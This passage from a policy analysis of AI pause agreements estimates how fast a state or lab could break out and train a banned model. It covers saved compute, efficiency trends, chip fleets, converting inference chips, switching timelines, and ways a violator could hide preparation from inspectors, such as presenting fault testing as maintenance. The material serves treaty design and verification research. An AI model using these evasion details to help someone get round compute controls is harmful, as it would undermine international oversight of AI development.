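DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further. On the rounded figures above, R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, of which V3 accounts for 3 × 10^24. A developer that downloaded V3 would therefore save about 75% of the computation and, on the same chips, finish in a quarter of the time it would take to start from nothing. That is a bigger head start than Iran would have had from ordinary reactor fuel, but a smaller one than from uranium enriched to 20%. The comparison is rough because subtracting one rounded estimate from another magnifies the error. Still, the remaining 10^24 FLOP is ten times MIRI's post-training limit, which would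 have allowed DeepSeek to add only about 3% to the computation already in V3.

The saving depends on how close the permitted model is to the forbidden one:

share of work saved = FLOP already in the permitted model ÷ FLOP needed for the forbidden model

If the forbidden model needs ten times as much training as the permitted one, existing weights save at most 10% of that training. They may save less, because a developer planning a much larger run would normally choose a model with more weights, and the old weights don't transfer directly to a larger model. Permitted weights are therefore little help to a violator that wants a new generation of model through scale alone, but they help far more when an existing model already has most of the dangerous ability and needs only some further training.

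Iran's enriched uranium could be shipped out of the country, and inspectors could weigh what remained. Governments have no equivalent way to account for model weights. Barnett notes that the best open models take up about a terabyte, and that ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints. A developer could hide one copy and delete the rest, and Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Other governments would have to take the destruction of GPT-6's weights largely on trust. Even if every copy were destroyed, a violator could start from the best public models, which the September proposal put six to eight months behind the leaders.

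### One success supplies the whole fleet

Copying matters even more once a breakout has succeeded. A developer needs to train a model only once, whereas Iran would have had to enrich more uranium for each additional bomb. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but then runs on only a few. If one copy needs eight chips, a fleet of 100,000 can run 12,500 copies as soon as training ends. The violator already has the fleet, because the agreement let it keep those chips to serve users.

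This also makes a late response much less useful. Once the finished weights are stored elsewhere, bombing the data centre destroys the chips but not the model. Governments would then have to monitor every cluster large enough to run the model, which Barnett considers substantially harder than restricting training. Stopping the run shortly before it finishes may not help much either, because the violator can resume from the last checkpoint if it has other chips. The response therefore has to take effect before the first forbidden model exists, and preferably well before.

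### Better methods shrink the target

The FLOP needed for a given level of AI performance falls from year to year because researchers find more efficient ways to train, while the 25 kg in a significant quantity stays fixed.

Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual reduction in the computation needed for a fixed level of performance, based on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the underlying result that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, this computation halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

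Newer estimates are higher but less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same level of ability with different amounts of training. It estimates that the training needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 2 to 400 each year, with a median of about 10, but calls the method "quite unreliable" because there were few models to compare. Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60. A threefold yearly reduction remains the best-supported long-run figure, though it may well be too low for current progress.

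The next table applies these rates to an agreement that starts with 12 months of computing time. It assumes that the number of chips stays the same and leaves out conversion time.

| Yearly reduction in FLOP needed | Computing time after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (low end of the Ho estimate) | 6.7 months | 3.7 months |
| 3 times (usual figure) | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| 10 times (newer median) | 5 weeks | 4 days |
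| 60 times (top of Barnett's range) | 6 days | under 3 hours |

Even at the usual rate of improvement in training methods, negotiators who wanted to preserve a full year of breakout time would have to cut the permitted number of chips by two-thirds every year or stop the methods from improving.

A ban on large runs might itself slow that improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger runs, so progress that seemed to come with time may have come largely from larger runs. If so, methods would improve more slowly under a cap. But a violator would get the benefits of scale as soon as it started a large run.

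Sudden improvements would be harder to manage than a steady trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. A leaked discovery of that size would cut a year of computing time to seven weeks. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research into better training methods. Plan A, the proposed US–Chinese pause, would let companies research new methods but require them to publish the results, and an international consortium would decide which methods were too dangerous to use. Forethought objects that the banned methods would accumulate, so a defector could adopt all of them almost instantly. Prohibiting the research is therefore the safer way to guard against breakout, provided governments can enforce it. Interviews with researchers might expose a secret human team, but Barnett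 warns that restrictions on people would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research.

### Later steps may go faster

According to the September proposal, each pound of enriched uranium takes the same work as the one before, while each advance in AI makes the next one easier. The uranium claim is true of quantity, but raising uranium's purity also gets easier as enrichment proceeds. The important difference is that AI models speed up the research that produces better models, whereas enriched uranium does not make the centrifuges spin faster.

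The best evidence of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

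The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers produced 1.4. The tasks had clear answers, whereas much real research does not. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

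Those figures are enough to test the two-to-three-year standard. If regulators correctly judged that a dangerous model was three years away at the earlier pace, it would be 2.7 years away at 1.1 times that pace, about 19 months away at 1.9 times, and just over a year away at 2.9 times. Uncertainty about the current pace could use up the whole safety margin even if regulators had judged the distance correctly.

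The pace could also keep rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That scenario assumes a year of unrestricted work at a leading company, not a breakout from a pause. An effective ban on AI research would interrupt the compounding while everyone complied. But from the first day of a breakout, a violator could use the permitted models as research assistants, running thousands of copies on chips it had not yet switched to training.

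## How long would a banned run take on today's fleets?

If negotiators count down to a run of a given size, the computing time follows from the same formula as before, with one factor added for slow networks:

T = S × C ÷ (N × P × u)

C is the run's total FLOP. N is the number of H100-equivalents the violator commits, and P is the peak speed of each, about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Utilisation, u, is the share of that peak the chips achieve. S is the added slowdown factor. It equals 1 when the network is intact, and the tables below use that value.

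With u at 0.4, one H100-equivalent performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A fleet of 100,000 would pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in about seven hours. It would reach 10^26 in 29 days and 10^27 in about 290 days.

The next table applies the formula to real models and legal thresholds. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the training totals. DeepSeek published the total for V3, and Epoch AI estimated those for OpenAI's models.

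| Training run | FLOP | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million | 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 8 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 23 hours | 2 hours | 27 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6 days | 15 hours | 3 hours |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 19 days | 46 hours | 9 hours |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 29 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
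| About 15 times GPT-5 | 10^27 | 290 days | 29 days | 6 days |
| About 150 times GPT-5 | 10^28 | 8 years | 290 days | 58 days |

Developers have disclosed little about the size of their training runs since early 2025. Epoch AI's long-term trend shows the largest language-model runs growing four- or fivefold a year. Extrapolating from GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, would put the largest runs at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. GPT-5 may not have been the largest model of its time, but the estimate suggests that a violator who wanted to clearly surpass existing models through scale alone would aim for 10^27 FLOP or more.

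The shortest times in the table are unrealistic because each update to a model's weights has to wait for the one before it. If a run uses 10 trillion tokens and each update draws on 100 million of them, it needs 100,000 updates. At one update per second, the run takes 28 hours, however many chips it uses. Engineers can put more text into each update, but past a certain point the extra text barely improves it. For small runs on huge fleets, about a day is a more realistic estimate than eight minutes.

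### Fleet size matters more than efficiency

Doubling N shortens the run exactly as much as doubling u. The difference is in how far each could plausibly vary.

Utilisation can't vary much. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents takes 58 days at a poor utilisation of 0.2 and 19 days at an excellent 0.6. Scher and colleagues assumed 0.5 in their estimate of training costs, which would give 23 days. A violator with inexperienced engineers would lose weeks to low utilisation, but not years.

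A violator could gain another factor of two by training entirely in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic, which would halve every time in the table if utilisation stayed the same. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes 8-bit formats as widely used for training at the major labs. A government estimating a rival's breakout time should probably assume the rival would train entirely in 8-bit.

Fleet size varies far more. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A training run the size of GPT-5's would have taken the whole 2023 fleet 18 or 19 days, while the 2025 fleet could do it in 26 hours.

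### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Only 12 to 16 million were probably running, because buyers need time to install the chips. Installation took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in spring 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. Like Iran's stored centrifuges, uninstalled chips would add nothing on the first day of a breakout but could join a long run before it ends.

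No equally direct count exists for December 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total sold would reach about 52 million. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and extending that trend gives nearly the same total. If installation takes three months, roughly 40 million would be running. Figures in Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, imply 44 million as early as July, but they come from a list that includes unfinished sites. Forty million is a reasonable round estimate, though it could be off by ten million in either direction.

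If an agreement did not limit chip numbers and a party's fleet kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a run that takes 29 days now would take 11 days a year later. If training methods also improved threefold, as they usually do each year, the run would take less than four days.

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the 40 million running chips are split the same way, about 29 million are in the United States and 4 million in China.

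Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower share for China, just over 5% at the end of 2025, because it counts what Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled chips. By its account, smugglers may have brought in more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2024, but probably not the millions needed to narrow the gap with American companies much. For breakout, the location of chips matters more than their ownership, because a government can seize foreign-owned servers on its own soil but not servers its companies rent abroad.

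Raw chip counts can badly overstate a fleet's computing power. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export controls, and Epoch AI rates it at 0.15 of an H100, so 100,000 H20s amount to 15,000 H100 equivalents. Even the converted figures may overstate China's capacity, because its largest source of computing power is now Huawei, whose chips may run below their rated speed in practice.

Google owned more AI chips than any other company at the end of 2025, about 5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta owned about 2.3 million. But other companies may be using some of an owner's chips, so the amount each AI lab uses is a better guide to what the lab could do alone. Epoch AI's estimates of each lab's usage in December 2025 are below, with the time its whole fleet would need for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

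| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 17 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 18 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 24 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 29 days |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 47 days |

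These fleets have grown since. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI imply that OpenAI's fleet would roughly quadruple during 2026, which would cut its time for the run from 17 days to about four. Capacity also changes hands quickly. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI). Inspectors who relied on an annual declaration of who uses which chips would have missed this change for months.

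No single building holds millions of H100-equivalents. The 60 or so sites on Liang's list have about 12 million in total, an average of 200,000 each. The largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which the company planned to expand to about 1.4 million. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or around 100,000 H100-equivalents if Colossus 2 has reached its planned size.

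The 100,000 column in the first table corresponds roughly to one very large Chinese site, and the 1 million column to the largest site in the world. A violator could commit 5 million only by linking many sites, and S might then be well above 1.

### How much of a fleet could a violator commit?

AI companies already use much of their computing power for work other than serving users. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and the rest to inference, and the research share was higher in 2024. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training.

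Little of this goes into the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI's earlier study of OpenAI found that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and other labs show the same pattern. If that still held in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. A lab that put all its compute except inference into one run could therefore more than double that run's compute without users noticing. With half of its 2025 fleet, OpenAI would need 33 days to perform 10^27 FLOP.

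An agreement would presumably shift this split toward inference, because companies would move the chips freed by the ban to serving customers rather than leave them idle and earning nothing. Taking half the fleet for a banned run would then mean taking half the capacity away from customers. The share a violator could commit would depend less on engineering than on how much disruption to customers it would accept.

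A government that has decided to break the agreement openly already expects sanctions and perhaps an attack, so it would probably accept a month of slower chatbots. It could ration access, cutting off free users first and keeping capacity for the army and hospitals. It would also want to keep some chips running the permitted models as research assistants. On these grounds, half the fleet is a reasonable middle estimate of the share it would divert to training, and nine-tenths is close to the maximum.

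Going from half to nine-tenths would cut OpenAI's 33 days to 18, a factor of 1.8. That is less than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips DeepMind uses.

A developer acting alone would have fewer chips to convert, because cloud providers own and operate some of the chips that run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's models to their customers, and Epoch AI estimates that serving the models this way used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft's own service for running OpenAI's models may use additional compute equal to up to 25% of OpenAI's whole fleet. The developers may be unable to redirect these chips to research, let alone to a banned run.

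A state could redirect them and many other chips. The five labs in the table probably used less than half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. About half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its own to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not establish whether cloud rental, in-house labs or AI features in ordinary products take the largest share of the big companies' fleets. An agreement that counted only the labs' chips would probably miss more than half of those a state could use.

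Under the middle estimate, China or the United States could finish a banned run in days or weeks. China has between 2 and 4 million running H100-equivalents, depending on whether one counts the chips it owns or those located there. Half of them would finish 10^27 FLOP in about two to four weeks, or four to eight if Huawei's chips and less experienced engineers halved the utilisation. Half of the American fleet, more than 14 million H100-equivalents, would finish the same run in about two days and 10^28 FLOP in three weeks. These figures optimistically assume that the chips could all work on one model over good networks. But even if S were 5, the American run of 10^27 FLOP would take ten days.

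### What the formula leaves out

Actual projects take longer than their final runs, for several reasons.

Training runs can fail because chips break or because training becomes unstable and the model stops improving. Engineers save checkpoints so they can go back a few hours instead of starting again, but they may not discover a bad design choice for weeks. Rahman notes that keeping the hardware together makes a run more resilient to faults and reduces how often engineers need to save checkpoints. A violator that linked many sites in a hurry would lose some of that benefit, and its engineers might never have worked at that scale.

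The experiments before a banned run could use more compute than the run itself. If OpenAI's compute use in 2024 is typical, a developer uses at least as much compute working out what to train as it does on the final training run. The developer could do part of this work in small permitted runs, but it couldn't learn from them whether a recipe that worked at 10^23 FLOP still works at 10^27.

Larger runs also need more data. Under the common "Chinchilla" rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text, a run of 10^27 FLOP would use nearly 3 trillion weights and around 60 trillion tokens. Established developers already have large text collections, and a newcomer could assemble one quietly because gathering text requires no banned computation. Data is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for a party that decides to break out on short notice.

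Finally, a model is not very useful after the main training run until post-training teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. For DeepSeek, this added about a fifth to the compute, from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 to a total of roughly 4 × 10^24 for R1. Rahman considers this stage easier to spread over scattered hardware than the main run, which means slow networks would hinder it less.

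Rough allowances for these steps make the breakout time considerably longer. By the formula, 1 million H100-equivalents would take 29 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. If the violator also needs experiments that use as much compute as the run, abandons one attempt halfway through, and spends a fifth of the run's compute on post-training, the total would be 78 days. With 5 million chips it would be 16 days, or 10 days if the violator had done its experiments before the breakout.

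## Can inference chips train, and how fast can they be switched?

The computing times above assume that every chip in a fleet can train and is already set up to do so. Most chips in service today can train, but how long operators would need to set up a whole fleet is much less certain, because nobody appears to have published a measurement.

### What training demands of a chip

Training needs far more memory than inference. To serve a model, a group of chips has to hold the weights, usually at one or two bytes each, plus working data for the conversations in progress. A common training method uses 16 bytes per weight. Two hold the weight and two hold its gradient, which measures how a change in that weight would affect the model's error. The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates, uses the other twelve to store a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages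 based on past gradients.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For serving, at one byte per weight, they fit on nine H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training at 16 bytes per weight takes 10.7 terabytes, which fills 135 H100s before counting the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. A large inference fleet has enough memory for this because it holds many copies of the model. Engineers would spread one training copy over chips that used to hold about fifteen serving copies.

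The chip also needs number formats suited to training. Gradients can be very small, and a format with too few bits rounds them to zero, so developers train in 16-bit or, increasingly, 8-bit arithmetic. Some inference now runs at 4 bits, and a chip that was fast only at 4 bits would be slow at training, whatever its advertised speed. But many inference servers already use training formats. DeepSeek serves V3 and R1 in the same formats it trained them in, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's 2025 description of its system.

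The backward pass is mainly a software problem, because someone has to write and tune the code for each type of chip. Nvidia's and Google's chips have had such code for years, but it may not exist for a new inference chip.

Finally, training needs fast links to many other chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that a group of chips training a model the size of R1 exchanges about 10^11 bytes per second with other groups, compared with about 10^6 for a group serving the model. They found a similar 100,000-fold difference when they ran small models on two servers with two chips each.

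Inference on large models still needs some fast links between chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running a DeepSeek model on 12 servers of eight H100s each, with different parts of the model on different servers. A fleet that serves models this way already has good connections among about a hundred chips. A large training run would need them among tens or hundreds of thousands, the size that *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives for the training clusters of companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

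### General chips and export chips

Nvidia designs its main data-centre chips for both training and inference, including the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. Earlier Google TPUs also did both (Quartz, 2026). Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* lists models trained on Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend chips. Inference fleets contain a great deal of this hardware. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance as extending from training deeper into inference.

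Some chips are weaker because Nvidia altered them to comply with American export rules. Epoch AI estimates that these China-specific models made up about 15% of Nvidia's sales while their export was legal. The H800 kept the H100's arithmetic speed for AI work but had slower links between chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. The later H20 kept fast memory but had only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

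The H20 is therefore far better suited to inference than to training. The American think tank IFP calculates that it is 20% faster than an H100 at inference. Tencent nevertheless appears to have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. IFP infers this from Tencent's publications and estimates that the run would have taken at least four months if the company had stayed below the cluster size that triggers American restrictions, about 2,700 H20s. The evidence is indirect, but nothing about the chip makes such a run implausible.

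China had roughly 1 million H20s in early 2025. Together they equal 150,000 H100s for training, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 19 days if good links connected them all. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than six months. In January 2026, the United States reopened a route for exporting H200s to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20 and well suited to large-scale training, and cites an estimate that the policy could let Chinese buyers acquire just under 1 million of them.

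### The inference chips of 2026

In April 2026, Google split its TPU line into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. The 8i matters most for breakout among the new inference chips because Google plans to use so many of them. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported in November that Google had cut its 2027 plans for the 8i by about 1 million chips, or roughly 20% of the line, according to Jiemian News's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026). That implies 2027 shipments of 4 to 5 million 8i chips.

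DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts 26 million AI chips from all makers in 2027, including 8 million from Google. The 8i would make up 15–20% of the total. This share is rough because it divides one analyst's figure by another's, and DIGITIMES breaks its forecast down by vendor and manufacturing process rather than by use.

The 8i can almost certainly train. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that "both chips can run various workloads", and the 8i supports the same programming frameworks as the 8t. Each 8i has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so 38 of them could hold the weights, gradients and optimiser data for DeepSeek-V3. The main disadvantage is that Google connects only 1,152 chips in an 8i pod, against 9,600 in an 8t pod, so a large run would have to send data between pods much more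 often.

OpenAI's Jalapeño, announced in June 2026, is more specialised. OpenAI calls it a design for language-model inference, "not a general-purpose accelerator", and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026) reports that it is designed only for inference. It may still be able to train. OpenAI wants it to match the throughput of leading accelerators, so it must be able to do a great deal of arithmetic. Inspectors would need to know its memory, number formats and links before they could exclude it from a breakout estimate.

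Nvidia's Groq 3 is the best candidate for a chip that cannot train a large model in practice. It stores data in a small, extremely fast memory on the chip itself. SiliconANGLE reports that a rack of 256 chips has 128 gigabytes of this memory, or half a gigabyte per chip. Six racks could hold DeepSeek-V3 for serving at one byte per weight, but training it would take 84 racks, or about 21,500 chips, just to store the weights, gradients and optimiser data. According to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, the earlier Groq chip also had a rigid design that needed close attention from programmers. That would make it harder to write an efficient backward pass.

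Number formats would be less of an obstacle, because the current Groq chip lacks 4-bit support, and 4-bit formats are more inference-oriented than 8-bit ones. ServeTheHome reports that the chip does not go below 8 bits and that its successor will add 4-bit support in 2027.

A data centre full of Groq racks would also contain chips that can train, because Nvidia sells the racks to work alongside its Rubin GPUs. The GPUs process the user's prompt, and then both kinds of chip generate the answer together. Nvidia announced full production of the racks in August 2026. An inspector who found Groq racks would therefore expect to find Rubin GPUs nearby.

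### Would a fleet of inference chips delay a breakout?

An agreement could require companies to serve users on chips that are good at inference and poor at training. If the fleet has to provide the same service as before, the delay depends on the ratio between the two abilities:

increase in computing time = relative inference speed ÷ relative training speed

An H20 runs inference at 1.2 times the speed of an H100 but trains at 0.15 times the speed, a ratio of 8. About 83,000 H20s could replace 100,000 H100s for inference, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would then take nearly eight months instead of 29 days. Chinese companies' 2025 order of 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion works out at about $12,300 per chip. At that price, the replacements would cost about $1 billion before servers and installation, which looks cheap for an eightfold delay.

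The factor of eight is too optimistic for many users. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the speed depends largely on how fast the chip can read the weights from memory, which the H20 does well. When a model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens at once, and arithmetic limits the speed, as in training. LMSYS measured 52,300 prompt tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 on a server with eight H100s. The model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, so that rate takes about 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Eight H20s are rated for only 2.4 × 10^15 in 8-bit arithmetic, and at the H100s' efficiency they would process only about 7,800 prompt tokens per second.

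Users who ask short questions would notice little change, but those who submit long documents or large codebases would wait several times longer. So would users of AI agents, which reread a lot of text as they work. A company could avoid these waits by installing more H20s, but enough of them to read prompts at the old rate could also train at the old rate. A breakout would therefore take between one and eight times as long, depending on how much extra waiting users would tolerate.

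Such a rule would also take years to have much effect unless governments made companies retire the general-purpose chips they already own. It would be less effective against reinforcement learning, a form of training that consists largely of inference.

### Switching a fleet, step by step

If the fleet instead consists of ordinary chips already connected by a network good enough for training, the operator first stops sending new requests to the chosen servers and either lets current requests finish or cuts them off. Most chatbot answers finish within minutes. Some agents work for hours, but an operator in a hurry would not wait for them.

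Engineers then replace the serving software with training software. The two often use the same drivers and frameworks, so engineers mostly need to copy a prepared package to every server and restart the servers. They also have to assign each chip its part of the model and its share of the data. A lab that trains models regularly has programs that do all of this.

The training data must also reach the site. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens take up about 59 terabytes at four bytes each, and a single 100-gigabit-per-second connection could deliver them in 80 minutes. The 60 trillion tokens of a 10^27 run would take a little over five hours. Images and video would take longer. Once the data arrives, a modern storage system can supply it fast enough. The system described in DeepSeek's *open infra index* reads 6.6 tebibytes per second across 180 servers and handles training data, saved checkpoints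 and inference, so DeepSeek would not need separate storage for each.

Engineers then test the system by checking every chip and link, running a small model across part of the fleet, comparing the results with a known run, and gradually adding more chips. Once the full system is stable, they start the real training run.

DeepSeek routinely makes this switch on a small scale. In 2025, it reported using all its nodes for inference during the busy daytime hours, then moving some of them to research and training at night, when traffic fell. It did not say how long the switch took, but one that used up most of the night would hardly have been worth making.

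DeepSeek's inference fleet was small but large enough to train a serious model. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives its cost as $87,072 a day at $2 per chip per hour, which implies an average of 1,814 H800s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. At 40% utilisation, 1,814 of them could repeat the computation behind V3 in about 53 days.

Other operators have worked on similar methods. Lyra, a scheduling system that Jiamin Li and colleagues described in 2023, lends idle inference servers to training jobs and recalls them when traffic rises. These examples are good evidence that the software change is quick, but weaker evidence about a prohibited training run. A scheduler can fill borrowed servers with many separate jobs that shrink or pause when necessary, while a single run on 100,000 chips needs them all to work together.

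### What slows a real switch

Hardware failures disrupt training much more than inference. If an inference server fails, the operator sends its users to other servers, but a chip failure during an ordinary training run usually stops the whole run, which then restarts from a checkpoint. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

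At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour and one on a million every three minutes. A restart can take longer than three minutes, so the larger run would make almost no progress unless its software could work around failures without stopping. Good engineering can greatly reduce the time lost to failures. Meta kept its chips doing useful training more than 90% of the time, and Google is aiming for over 97% with the 8t, partly by automatically routing data around broken links. But a fleet that has only served users may contain thousands of slightly faulty chips and cables that nobody had reason to replace, and operators would have to find them by testing.

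Swings in power demand are another difficulty. Thousands of chips in a training run calculate together and then wait for data together, so their electricity use rises and falls in unison. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts. Inference servers handle different requests at different times, which evens out the demand, and a site designed for steady demand may not tolerate sudden swings. Operators can smooth the swings with batteries or by making idle chips do useless calculations, though this wastes some power.

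Fleets also contain several kinds of chip. In an ordinary training run, every group of chips waits for the slowest group before the next update, so engineers have to give weaker chips less work or leave them out. Nvidia chips and TPUs also need different low-level code. Developers can still combine different chips. Hugging Face lists Amazon's Nova Pro as trained on Trainium and Nvidia chips, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan as trained on Ascend and Nvidia chips. But a violator in a hurry would probably start with its largest uniform group. Mixed fleets will become a bigger problem if DIGITIMES is right that custom chips such as TPUs will make up 59% of shipments in 2027.

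Location can be the worst obstacle to conversion. Operators place some inference sites close to users to reduce delays, and these sites may lack a network suited to training. Rebuilding the network could take longer than any other step.

Lost revenue would matter more to a firm than to a state. If DeepSeek had charged R1's full price for every token, its fleet would have earned $562,027 a day, or about $310 per chip. Its actual income was lower because it charged less for V3, gave discounts at night and let people use its app for free. At $310 per chip per day, diverting a million chips from customers for a 29-day run would cost about $9 billion. Prices have changed since 2025, so this figure indicates only the scale of the loss. DeepSeek avoids most of this cost by diverting chips only when demand is low, but a violator could not return the fleet to serving customers every morning.

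### Days or weeks

Without a measured conversion time for a whole fleet, the best available comparison is how long new hardware takes to enter production. Large cloud companies brought Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation needed, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Converting a fleet that is already running should take less time, since its power, cooling and basic software already work. But those companies had Nvidia's help, which a country under sanctions might lose on the first day.

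The table gives rough estimates for a fleet of around 100,000 similar chips on an intact network. Both columns assume the engineers have trained large models before. The first also assumes they have already written the code, copied the data and rehearsed on smaller groups of chips, while the second assumes they start when the order arrives.

| Step | Prepared | Unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Drain traffic | under an hour | up to a day |
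| Load training software | a few hours | 2–5 days |
| Bring in data | already done | 1–3 days |
| Test chips and network | 1–3 days | 1–3 weeks |
| Trial runs and scaling up | 1–3 days | 1–2 weeks |
| Total | 2–6 days | about 2–6 weeks |

DeepSeek's nightly switches and the data calculations support the short times for the first three steps. The estimates for the last two steps, which make up most of the total, have the least evidence. Preparation could shorten those steps considerably, because a company can test its inference servers for faults beforehand and describe the tests as maintenance.

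A lab could also start a banned run on the chips it already uses for research and training, about half the fleet in OpenAI's case, and add inference servers as they passed their tests. For a run that takes a month, a prepared conversion of less than a week makes only a modest difference. Conversion time matters more for the largest fleets. For the two-day run on half of the American fleet, getting the chips to work together would probably take engineers longer than the training itself.

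## How much would limits on the links between chips slow a breakout?

Switching a fleet to training in a few days achieves little if the chips exchange data too slowly to train together. An agreement could deliberately slow that exchange by restricting the links between chips while letting companies keep the chips themselves. The delay would enter the computing-time formula as S, the slowdown factor, which is 1 in every table so far.

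A party that cheats in secret has to train within the limit on links, because removing it would alert inspectors, but a party in open breakout can abandon the limit on the first day. S therefore measures the protection against covert diversion, while the protection against open breakout depends on how long the violator would need to restore the links.

### Why serving users takes so little communication

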